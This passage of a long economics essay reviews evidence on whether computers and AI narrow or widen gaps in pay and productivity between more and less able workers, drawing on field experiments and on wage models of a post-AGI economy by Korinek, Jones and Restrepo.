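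Test scores from adolescence also miss whatever people learn at work. Lochner, Park and Shin (2025) used wages instead in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.* They followed 3,766 American men between 1970 and 2012 and subtracted the part of each man's hourly wage predicted by his schooling, race and experience. The rest reflects both skill and luck. Luck mostly fades within a few years, so if men who earned more than predicted in 1980 still do so in 1990, the likely reason is skill. If these lasting gaps shrink, employers are probably paying less for the same skill.

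By this method, the return to unobserved skill was fairly stable until the mid-1980s, then fell by about half, mostly before 2000. The return also declined substantially in tax and social security records. The method assumes that highly skilled men did not lose their skills faster than others. Memory tests of older men supported that assumption, though recalling a list of words is a narrow measure of skill at work. Unobserved skill is broader than cognitive ability, since it includes reliability, tact and anything else that keeps a man's pay high for years.

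### Wider gaps among people with equal schooling

Pay gaps among Americans with the same schooling and experience have grown since the 1970s. Chinhui Juhn, Kevin Murphy and Brooks Pierce drew attention to this growth in 1993 and attributed it to employers paying more for ability. Many economists agreed. If they were right, computers made ability more valuable, and the British finding is either an exception or a mistake.

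Lemieux (2006) objected that the workforce had become older and better educated, and that pay varies more among such workers. Some of the increase, but not all of it, would therefore have happened even if nobody's skills had changed in value. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, acknowledge that research on widening gaps within education groups, including a 2015 study of British graduates by Joanne Lindley and Steven McIntosh, fits their account less well.

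Both sets of findings can be true, because a pay gap depends on how much employers pay for skill and how much people differ in skill. If the price of skill halves while the differences in skill triple, the pay gap grows by half. Lochner and colleagues conclude that something like this happened in the United States. The spread of test scores among teenagers had barely changed, so most of the new differences must have arisen later in life. Men's skills could diverge, for example, if some were trained on new systems at work while others lost their trades.

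If that is correct, American men's pay became more unequal while depending less on the ability they had when they started work. More of the inequality came from what happened to them during their careers. This differs from levelling, because inequality rose, and from displacement by capital, because most people still lived on wages.

### Did computers do it?

A trend across British cohorts cannot by itself show how computers affected the pay of able people. Between the working lives of people born in 1940 and those born in 1984, unions shrank, factories closed and many more women built long careers. Any of these changes could also have affected the pay of able people relative to others.

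University expansion is a more specific problem, because the productivity estimates depend directly on headcounts. The top third of ability outnumbered the bottom third by 6.6 to 1 among graduates born between 1940 and 1954, but by 4.1 to 1 among those born between 1970 and 1984. Able graduates had become relatively scarcer, which should have raised their relative pay. By the formula above, if their relative pay had stayed the same, the estimated productivity ratio would still have fallen by about 17 per cent, compared with the full fall of 23 per cent, from 3.3 to 2.5. So most of the result for graduates depends on the assumed value of ρ, which came from research on how employers substitute graduates for non-graduates. If employers can replace an able graduate with a less able one more easily than they can replace a graduate with a non-graduate, the true fall was smaller.

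The expansion also favoured well-off families. According to RFBerlin's *Should we keep expanding the number of university graduates?*, a summary by the same researchers, the share of graduates who combined low ability with an advantaged background rose from 5 to 7 per cent, while the share who combined high ability with a disadvantaged background fell from 12.8 to 10.4 per cent. Well-connected parents could have raised the pay of low-scoring graduates even without computers. The main model excludes this possibility by assuming that background affects pay only through education, but a version without that assumption gave much the same results.

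The wage data are another weakness, because they cover only 2009 to 2019, when the oldest cohort was at least 55 and the youngest was between 25 and 49. Ichino and colleagues estimated pay for the rest of each career from typical patterns of pay by age, which they allowed to differ by sex and education but not by ability. But able people's lead in pay tends to grow early in a career. If it keeps growing into middle age, the method would make the lead look smaller in the youngest cohort even if technology had not affected it.

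Evidence from particular occupations does not settle whether software reduced able workers' pay advantage by helping weaker workers more. In the British data, the advantage also fell within cognitive and non-routine jobs, where software should help weaker workers most. But the survey recorded only the jobs people held when interviewed, and about 3,000 of the oldest cohort had none, presumably because they had retired. In the American survey, returns to skill fell by similar amounts in routine, cognitive and social occupations. If help from software were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in cognitive work.

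It is therefore plausible but unproven that computers led employers to pay less for a given amount of ability or skill. The evidence that employers did come to pay less is stronger, since researchers found signs of it in two countries with different data and methods. The size of the drop is uncertain, and the Swedish results suggest that it did not happen everywhere.

### From computers to AI

Bigoni and colleagues compare AI with two kinds of tool. A crane makes a weak person and a strong one almost equally good at lifting, while a hammer does more for the strong one. They think computers worked more like cranes for cognitive ability, but they warn against assuming that AI will do the same. Their evidence comes from one country and mixes the effects of technology with those of social change, and AI is spreading faster than computers did and into different kinds of work.

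Pay since the 1980s is evidence against treating graduates and able people as the same group, as forecasts about AI often do. A technology can raise the value of a degree while lowering the value of being cleverer than other graduates. Experiments can test directly whether current AI tools help weaker workers more than stronger ones.

This history doesn't show what would happen if machines took over the non-routine thinking too. The weaker architect gains from design software because the client still needs an architect. If AI could design the building alone, both architects could lose the commission, and their difference in ability would no longer affect what either could charge.

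## Experiments on who gains from AI help, 2023 to 2026

Suppose two people do the same job, and working alone, one produces 50 units of work a day and the other 100. Their employer then brings in an AI that can produce 80, and each worker hands in either their own output or the AI's, whichever is better. The weaker worker now hands in 80 and the stronger one still hands in 100, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.25. If the AI could produce 150, both would hand in 150, so the gap would vanish, but neither worker would be adding anything.

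Both cases assume that people can tell good AI work from bad. Suppose instead that the AI produces 150 on some days and equally polished but worthless work on others. The weaker worker can't tell the difference and hands in everything, while the more able worker spots the failures and does the work unaided on those days. Each worker's average daily output depends on how often the AI succeeds.

| Share of days on which the AI succeeds | Weaker worker | Abler worker | Ratio |
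|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 30 | 110 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 60 | 120 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 90 | 130 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 135 | 145 | 1.1 |

An AI that succeeds less than 40 per cent of the time widens the gap, and below a third, the weaker worker would do better to ignore it. Above 40 per cent, the gap narrows because there are fewer failures to catch. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar result in a more general setting, where knowing where an AI will fail becomes less useful as the AI becomes more reliable.

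### Early results: the weakest gained most

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them a chat assistant built on an early GPT model. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the firm's best agents, and suggested replies while agents talked to customers. With its help, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 per cent more. Leigh (2026) points out in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

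This is probably because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of field evidence, reports that the gains were also larger for unusual problems. That fits the same explanation, since even good agents have little practice with rare problems. The review also reports that among doctors using AI to write up their notes, those who had been slow at paperwork saved the most time.

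Other early studies pointed the same way. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise the main ones:

- **Writing.** Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professional writing tasks to 444 graduates. Access to ChatGPT improved quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83. People who had written worse without it gained more.
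- **Consulting.** In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI raised the quality of work by about 43 per cent for the weaker half and 17 per cent for the stronger half.
- **Programming.** In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, with larger effects for the less experienced.

The consulting experiment also included a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 was bad at it. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without, according to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to this research. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so which tasks it failed at matters less than the fact that well-educated professionals accepted its mistakes.

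### The experiment on education

All these studies compared people whom employers had already chosen for the same kind of work, so the differences between them were smaller than in the general population. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, from survey companies' panels. One group had finished at least half of a university or other post-school course, and the other had not.

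In an experiment in late 2025, all participants received the same email from an imaginary boss describing a problem in a business. They had to read several sources of information, work out the cause and write a reply proposing a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without it, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. The assistant raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the more educated by 0.834, which narrowed the gap by about three quarters, to 0.139.

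The remaining gap came partly from how people used the assistant. More educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work somewhat better. Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did 0.171 standard deviations better than similar people who hadn't, so they had learned a little. But they were again behind the more educated, by 0.200 standard deviations. Participants who had relied heavily on the assistant did much better on these questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task.

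How much of their improvement people keep once they stop using AI seems to depend on the task. For *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues trained 573 consultants to use ChatGPT and gave them data-science problems outside their skills. Their scores rose while they had the tool, though not to the level of expert data scientists. Afterwards, without it, they answered technical questions no better than the control group.

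The Argentine result is strong evidence about education but only indirect evidence about cognitive ability, because the experiment was not designed to compare people by ability. A technology can affect graduates and able people in opposite ways, as the British data on computers showed. The result also comes from a single task that took about 20 minutes and required no specialist knowledge. AI has no education gap to close on tasks that people do equally well without AI, whatever their schooling, as in a British study that Cruces and colleagues mention.

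### When stronger users pull ahead

A debating competition produced the opposite result. In *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2026) studied university debaters with and without generative AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), summarising an earlier version of that paper in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, report that the abler debaters were 12 per cent more likely to win with AI, while the weaker ones did about as well as they did without it. A debater who asks AI for arguments gets plenty but must still choose the ones that will stand up to an opponent, whereas the customer-support assistant mostly offered replies that had worked before.

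Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment in which small-business owners in Kenya, who face similarly open-ended choices, received business advice from an AI. On average, the advice made no significant difference to revenue or profit, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. This resembles the 20 per cent row of the table, but there are other possible explanations, such as that struggling owners may have less money to carry out good advice.

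Studies of programmers disagree about who gains more from AI. A study of more than 160,000 developers found that gains were concentrated among the experienced, but the three field experiments did not. The study observed people who had chosen to use AI, whereas the experiments controlled who had access to it, so part of the difference may come from who takes up a new tool and how they use it.

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed about 52,000 people playing chess against computer opponents on Lichess, a free website where players can ask a very strong program to show them their mistakes in a finished game. Players requested these reviews after 21 per cent of their wins but only 11 per cent of their losses, although reviewing losses was associated with later improvement and reviewing wins with getting slightly worse. Stronger players were more willing to review their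 losses, and each review was associated with about three quarters more improvement in the stronger half of players than in the weaker half.

When Riedl and Bogert adjusted for who chose to use the feedback, its average effect on play disappeared, apparently because keen players would have improved anyway. The adjustment relies on debatable assumptions, such as treating a player's first use of the feature as if access to it had changed at random. The study also concerns learning from AI after a game, with the next game played alone. Anyone allowed to consult the program during a game could beat the world champion, and differences in chess ability would hardly matter. So the chess results do not contradict the customer-support results. They suggest that free access to a good teacher is not enough to level skills, because people differ in how they use it.

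### Knowing how good you are

Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time but feels 90 per cent sure will overrule an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such misjudgments in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 people online how likely it was that the person in each photograph was over 21, with AI assistance assigned at random. They measured each participant's accuracy and calibration, meaning how close the participant's average confidence came to that accuracy.

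AI narrowed the performance gap in this experiment too, because people with low accuracy gained more from it. But among people of equal accuracy, those who judged their own ability better gained more, and people who knew their accuracy was low gained the most. The published version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, estimates that AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much if nobody misjudged their own ability.

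Because guessing ages is an odd task, Martin (2026), who also worked on the photograph experiment, looked for the same pattern in data on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. AI raised the radiologists' average accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent. Taken alone, higher initial accuracy was weakly linked to smaller gains, and chance could just about explain the link. Among equally calibrated radiologists, the link was clear, and each standard deviation of extra accuracy went with a gain 0.69 percentage points smaller. Each standard deviation of better calibration went with a gain 0.49 points larger.

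Both differences are large next to an average gain of half a point. The link with accuracy looked weaker at first because the more accurate radiologists, who had less to gain from AI, also tended to be better calibrated and better at using it. The calibration results were less firm than the accuracy results, and in several smaller subsets of the data they could have been due to chance.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a trial in which 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spent three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group used the free version of ChatGPT, and the other used any other resources. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the final exam. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most. The best predictor was skill in questioning the AI and checking its answers, and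 students with little of this skill gained hardly anything or did worse. The students rated this skill themselves, so confidence may explain some of the result. Giving beginners a map of the topics to cover made their results less uneven.

If Anand and Idan are right, AI could weaken the link between ability and performance without making performance more equal, because performance would depend on skill with AI instead. That skill may be easier to teach than general ability, but proper tests of both could also show that it depends on general ability.

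### Agents that do the whole task

The tools in the early experiments suggested text or code, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent carries out a whole task, such as writing, running and correcting a program. Most evidence on who gains from agents comes from usage records of people who chose their own tools and tasks.

The largest body of such evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of those about how to do it. The agent did more work per instruction when users knew more about the problem. According to Anthropic's figures, as reported in *Who the Agent Rewards*, sessions with novices reached verified success about 15 per cent of the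 time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediate and expert users. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users.

Experts did better in these results, but "expertise" here means command of the particular problem. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly how the accounts should reconcile counts as an expert. Results were close to level across occupations, with people in nearly every major occupation succeeding at coding tasks about as often as software engineers did. The agent had greatly reduced the advantage of being able to write code, but knowing what the code should do still helped. Most of that remaining advantage came from getting past the novice stage, since experts did only slightly better than intermediate users.

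Anthropic sells the agent, and its analysis was not an experiment. Anthropic also judged users' expertise from how each session went, including whether the user corrected the agent or the other way around, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

Smaller studies suggest how expertise helps. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they analysed data with an agent. Experts broke the work into steps and questioned the output, while novices pasted in the task and accepted what came back. The novices' work often looked just as complete, but differed in whether the analysis was valid and whether the person could defend it. *Agentic Interactions* describes large differences in "machine fluency", or skill at instructing an agent to do what one wants, among people whose agents acted for them.

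Novices who can't see such a difference in their own work may think they have caught up. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, suggested in 2024 that AI could let people with less training do expert work. By October 2026 he was warning young professionals about "the illusion of competence", and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, reported that he expected AI to widen differences in skill. Experienced people can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an AI evaluation group, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

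One large randomised experiment did use an agent that handled whole tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. The agent took on standard enquiries, less than a tenth of the total, while a worker watched and stepped in when necessary. Chats became shorter, but customers rated the ones the agent handled much lower. Workers who stepped in dealt well with technical failures but less well with customers who were already angry, partly because they put less effort into those chats. The main results concern speed and customer satisfaction, so they do not settle whether strong or weak workers gain more from an agent.

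AI therefore still levels people in one respect, because those without a technical skill can have an agent do the work that requires it. Researchers don't yet know whether less able people catch up with more able people when both direct agents. A good trial would measure participants' cognitive ability, then give them all the same agent and the same long task.

### Is judgment the scarce skill?

Agrawal and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating prediction, which is working out how likely each outcome is, from judgment, which is deciding how much each outcome matters. On their account, customer-support agents differ mainly in how well they predict what will solve a problem. AI can supply that prediction, so the weaker agents catch up. In debates, AI produces suggestions, and people with better judgment pick the promising ones. Agrawal and colleagues expect pay gaps to narrow where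 workers differ mainly in prediction and to widen where they differ mainly in judgment.

Picking the argument most likely to convince a judge is also a prediction, though, and a better AI could do it. So could an AI that is good at estimating when its own answers are wrong. Much of what people call judgment in working with AI could then lose its value in the same way as other predictions. People would still have to decide what they want, since they cannot simply hand that over, but those who score high on reasoning tests have no special authority in it. For example, a customer having a kitchen designed may know better than the architect how she wants to live.

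The economist Glenn Loury uses judgment in the broader sense. In a column for the magazine *UnHerd*, Loury (2026) compares AI with eyeglasses, which stopped bad eyesight from ruling people out of most jobs, even though they did not give everyone perfect vision. AI might similarly stop average reasoning from ruling people out. For example, a nurse practitioner with a diagnostic tool could come close to a specialist in some respects.

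But Loury expects AI to complement high-level thinking in the near to medium term and to widen inequality before any levelling. In his example, a junior analyst uses AI to produce a financial report. A less experienced person may accept the report as it is, while a more experienced one checks its assumptions and sometimes throws it away. He adds that children from stable, well-off homes are more likely to learn this kind of judgment. A theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), gives some support to the sequence he expects. In its model, the most knowledgeable people always gain from AI, while the least knowledgeable gain only when it is advanced enough.

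The debating and Kenyan results support Loury's forecast, but in most of the controlled experiments levelling appeared at once, which goes against it. Whether he is right depends on how much work resembles the financial report and how long AI reports keep needing that kind of checking. The eyeglasses comparison would fail if an AI did the analyst's whole job, because glasses only help people to read. Such an AI would make good judgment in analysts unnecessary.

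Bigoni and colleagues ask whether AI equalises or amplifies differences in cognitive ability. They think most early studies point to equalising, but call the evidence "fragmentary and inconclusive". They expect abler people to gain more when time is short, because asking good questions and checking answers takes time, while weaker people could catch up if time were unlimited. To test this, they propose measuring participants' cognitive ability and then dividing them into three groups: no AI, AI with a tight deadline, and AI without a deadline.

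The Argentine experiment fits the second half of their prediction, since participants could take up to an hour and the less educated largely caught up. But it had no rushed group for comparison. Customer-support agents work under time pressure, and the weaker ones still gained most. Their assistant offered suggestions without needing a good question first, and time pressure may matter less with tools of that kind.

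### Equal output and equal pay

Even if AI made everyone's work equally good, pay would not have to become equal. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to how they ranked against people with the same level of education and the same access to AI. The average payment was therefore the same in every group, and closing three quarters of the performance gap did not change the gap in pay. Employers set pay by other rules, but those rules also matter alongside the work itself. At Alibaba, a worker received the usual credit for a routine chat even if the AI agent had handled all of it.

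Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that the experiments give everyone the same task, while people in real firms do different tasks. For example, a junior lawyer drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. If AI drafts the memos, the junior may catch up with the partner at drafting just as the firm stops needing a junior to draft. AI could also raise output more in well-paid office work than in care or cleaning, which would widen gaps between occupations even while narrowing them within each one.

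But if AI lets more people do accountancy, they can compete for accountants' jobs, which holds down accountants' pay. Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum find that the predicted gains in productivity tend to widen pay differences, while easier entry to skilled occupations tends to narrow them. Which effect is larger probably varies across the economy. None of this covers income from owning the machines, which Leigh notes could make total incomes less equal even if wages converged.

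A worker's pay also depends on what the AI could do without them. In the example at the start of this section, the AI produces 80 alone. The weaker worker also produces 80 with the AI, so they add nothing, while the abler worker adds 20. If the AI cost almost nothing to run and needed no operator, an employer would pay the weaker worker nothing and the abler one at most 20. The two workers' output would be more equal than ever, but the weaker worker would lose all their pay and the abler one at least four fifths of theirs.

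In the customer-support study, a person still had to deal with the customer, so the assistant was worth little by itself. The Argentine results are less reassuring, because people who used the assistant intensively did well on the main task even when they put little time or effort into it. This suggests that the assistant produced much of what they handed in.

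## What economic models say about wages after AGI, 2018 to 2026

Economic models describe how pay across a whole economy would change if AI could do many jobs alone. The results depend mostly on whether people are still essential to some part of production. Automation can raise wages a great deal while they are, but after that the cost of running the machines limits pay, and the limit could be lowest for skills that now pay well.

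Most of the models treat a job as a bundle of tasks, following work that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. In their account, automation takes tasks away from workers, but the economy also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. AGI makes these new tasks a less reliable source of work for people, because a machine that can do all existing work can probably learn new work too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) supports this by breaking work into very small operations. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, composing sentences and reading students' faces. A new occupation such as writing instructions for AI systems combines small operations people already performed, so an AI that had mastered them could do the new job too.

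### Why wages can rise before they fall

In Korinek and Suh's model, people can do every task, and machines can do those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as technology improves. Tasks are complements, so more of one raises the value of the others. A simple version shows the effect on pay. Suppose machines can do a fraction *m* of all tasks, and firms spread their capital *K* evenly over those tasks and their labour *L* evenly over the rest. If it is fairly hard to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output is

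*Y* = 1 / (*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²/*L*).

The wage is what one more unit of labour would add, which works out at *Y*²(1 − *m*)²/*L*². With labour set at 1, the model gives these figures:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 40 | 17.9 | 12.8 | 71% |
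| 100% | 40 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 2% |

In the last row, no task requires a person, so people work on the same tasks as machines and output is *K* + *L*.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise when machines take over half the tasks, because people concentrate on the other half and machines supply plenty of everything else. When machines do 80 per cent of tasks, so few still need a person that labour is no longer scarce, and the wage gain disappears. Ten times as much capital makes labour scarce again and raises wages to a new high. They call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. But at full automation a worker adds only what one more machine would add, however much capital there is, so the wage returns to its level before any automation, even though the economy is 41 times as rich.

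Korinek and Suh also simulated how wages might change over time. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can keep rising. In two other scenarios, machines become able to do every task, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. In both, output grows about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly automates much cognitive work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse there too, but recover once firms have built enough capital.

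Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". For example, the space shuttle Challenger was lost because one seal failed, and improving the rest of the shuttle would not have made up for it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express this with a formula like the one above, but with an elasticity of 0.3, so a shortage of one task reduces output even more. Even with unlimited amounts of every other task, the scarcest task limits output.

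Their best evidence comes from computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Computing became so cheap that using far more of it did not raise its share. But these data mostly predate the boom in AI data centres.

If automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti expect American growth to reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar the two economists gave, full automation takes the labour share of income towards zero in the long run in their model, but incomplete automation takes capital's share towards zero, even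 if only a few tasks remain unautomated.

### Who gains while people are still needed

The income from a weak link goes to whoever can do that task. Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Software that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones thinks that automating three quarters of a job can raise its pay, but that automating all of it, as self-driving cars could do to Uber driving, lowers its pay.

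Wages also depend on which tasks the machine takes over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work went to computers. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, and the remaining work needed more expertise, so fewer people could do the job and it paid better. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, so more people could do the job and it paid less. In the same way, an AI that takes over the easy part of a lawyer's work would favour the most able lawyers, while one that takes over the hard part would favour people who could not have become lawyers before.

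Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, group workers by their relation to AI rather than by skill level. In their model, pay for the engineers and researchers who build AI grows faster than the economy, because other employers must compete with AI companies to hire them. Pay for translators, routine programmers and others whom AI can replace falls in absolute terms as AI becomes more productive. Pay for doctors, teachers and managers, who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to produce it, grows as fast as the economy.

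The people who build AI generally have high cognitive ability, so in this model pay becomes more closely linked to ability at the top, at least for a while. But the model assumes that AI can never take over the work of building AI, and several AI companies are trying to develop AI that can.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides tasks by whether a machine can measure success at them. Success at checking a proof, for instance, is easier to measure than success at calming a frightened patient. In its model, competition drives the price of measurable work down towards the cost of computing, however skilled the work is. Pay for other work rises with the productivity of the whole economy, but only until someone finds a way to measure that work.

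Wages can rise while workers' share of income falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the labour share falls whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is above 1, but wages fall only when it is above 1/*α*, where *α* is the share of income that goes to conventional capital. If *α* is a third, the threshold for wages is 3, so at any elasticity between 1 and 3, wages rise each year while the labour share falls.

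### When thinking pays less than manual work

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which some workers are better at cognitive tasks and others at manual ones. Ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, while AI lowers it. With enough AI, cognitive workers start to want manual jobs. Growiec and colleagues consider this a threshold in AI development comparable to human-level performance on tests, partly because the best way to tax AI changes when the economy crosses it.

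Growiec and colleagues assume in their model that AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay. They support this assumption with evidence from European regions, but they do not estimate how much AI it would take to make cognitive workers switch to manual work. They think the switch could happen soon.

In the model, workers changing occupations would also limit the reversal. As with actuaries competing for cleaners' jobs, every accountant who became a gardener would narrow the pay gap between the two occupations. A large gap could last only if cognitive workers were bad at manual work or could not get into it. Someone who was good at both could always take the better-paid job, so high cognitive ability would stop raising that person's pay but would not lower it.

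### When machines can do everything

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek uses three simple economies to explain how AGI could affect wages. In farming societies, land was scarce and people were plentiful, so wages stayed near subsistence. Industry made labour scarce, and average pay rose to about 20 times subsistence. He argues that with AGI, machines are a perfect substitute for people, so labour in effect becomes plentiful as machines do.

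*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this last economy in detail. In the model, AGI can do cognitive work and, by controlling machines, physical work. The main input is compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems, which economists treat as a form of capital. An AI needs *α* units of compute to do the work a person does in a given time. The value of *α* varies by task, but AGI means it is finite for every task. The amount of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

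Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy and food, advancing science and keeping order. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics.

All bottleneck work is eventually automated. Suppose only people grew food while AI did everything else. As the output of everything else multiplied, food would become extremely expensive, until it was worth using compute to farm.

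This seems to contradict comparative advantage, the principle that two countries both gain if each specialises in what it does relatively best, even if one is better at everything. Restrepo replies that when one country is much bigger than the other, as the AI economy is in his model, the bigger one produces both goods and sets their prices.

After that, a person who does a job saves the compute that the job would otherwise have used, so people count as a kind of extra compute. If *Q* is the amount of compute and *H*(*s*) the number of people with skill *s*, output is

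*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the sum over all skills of CEU(*s*) × *H*(*s*)).

*A* is what one unit of compute produces. CEU(*s*), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work that a person with skill *s* can do. People choose that work because it saves the most compute. Their wage is the value of what they save:

*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*).

Supplementary work left to people pays less than this formula gives. If it paid more, it would be cheaper to automate it.

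### An analyst and a carer

Suppose an economy consists of an analyst who earns 60 and a carer who earns 20. AGI then arrives and can do the analyst's work with 1 unit of compute and the carer's with 10. Each unit of compute produces 8.

| | Pay before | Compute needed to replicate | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 | 1 | 8 |
| Carer | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 11 | 88 |

Total wages rise by 10 per cent, but the analyst loses almost nine tenths of his pay and the carer earns four times what she did. The analyst was better paid because few people could do his work. That scarcity no longer matters in the new economy, because an employer can run a machine instead. Caring now pays more than the analyst's work because it needs more computation, as Moravec's observation about seeing and moving suggests it might. Wages are also less equal, even though pay no longer follows ability.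 The higher earner used to make 3 times as much as the lower earner and now makes 10 times as much.

That result depends on the analyst being unable to care for people. If he could do it as well as she does, he would switch, and each would earn 80. Adding a carer would not lower pay, because the price of the alternative machine sets it. In the extreme case that Restrepo's model allows, everyone can do every job and earns the same. Pay could still differ within a job, because a carer who did twice as much work as another would save twice as much compute and earn twice as much. Ability could therefore still matter wherever it made people better at work that was hard to replicate.

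Wages then become a small part of income as compute grows. With 100 units of compute, output is 8 × (100 + 11) = 888, and the two workers earn 88, or about 10 per cent of it. With 1,000 units, output is 8,088. Neither worker's pay has fallen, but their combined share is now about 1 per cent, and the other 8,000 goes to whoever owns the compute.

The real labour share might take a while to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that one human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore do at least 8,000 times as much computation as all those computers could. If copying a person took as much computation as the brain uses, compute would have to double at least 13 times before it accounted for half of all income. More efficient software could make that happen years sooner.

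In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht doubts that the labour share would fall to zero. For that to happen, investing in more capital would have to remain worthwhile forever, even after depreciation, and rapid progress speeds up depreciation by making last year's AI obsolete.

Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, which makes all production more efficient and can keep wages rising. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and new ideas are moderately hard to find (his parameter *β* set at 2), technology improves by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. Wages then grow at the same rate as technology, doubling about every seven years, while labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero.

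### Why total wages do not fall, and compared with what

Restrepo proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as they were without it. In the proof, 1 per cent of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, move to a zone without AI. There they can produce what they would have produced before AGI, which is 1 per cent of the old total wages. The rest of the economy loses what they now add, which is 1 per cent of the new total wages. A competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so the move cannot raise output, and the new total wages must be at least as large as the old.

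Restrepo's argument applies to total wages and not to each worker's wage, as the analyst found. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already earn more because of computers. In the table of Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 1.0 both with no automation and with full automation, which satisfies the theorem, but a worker who starts at 12.8 under partial automation loses 92 per cent. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection. They consider it "unclear" whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

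### Scarce land and energy

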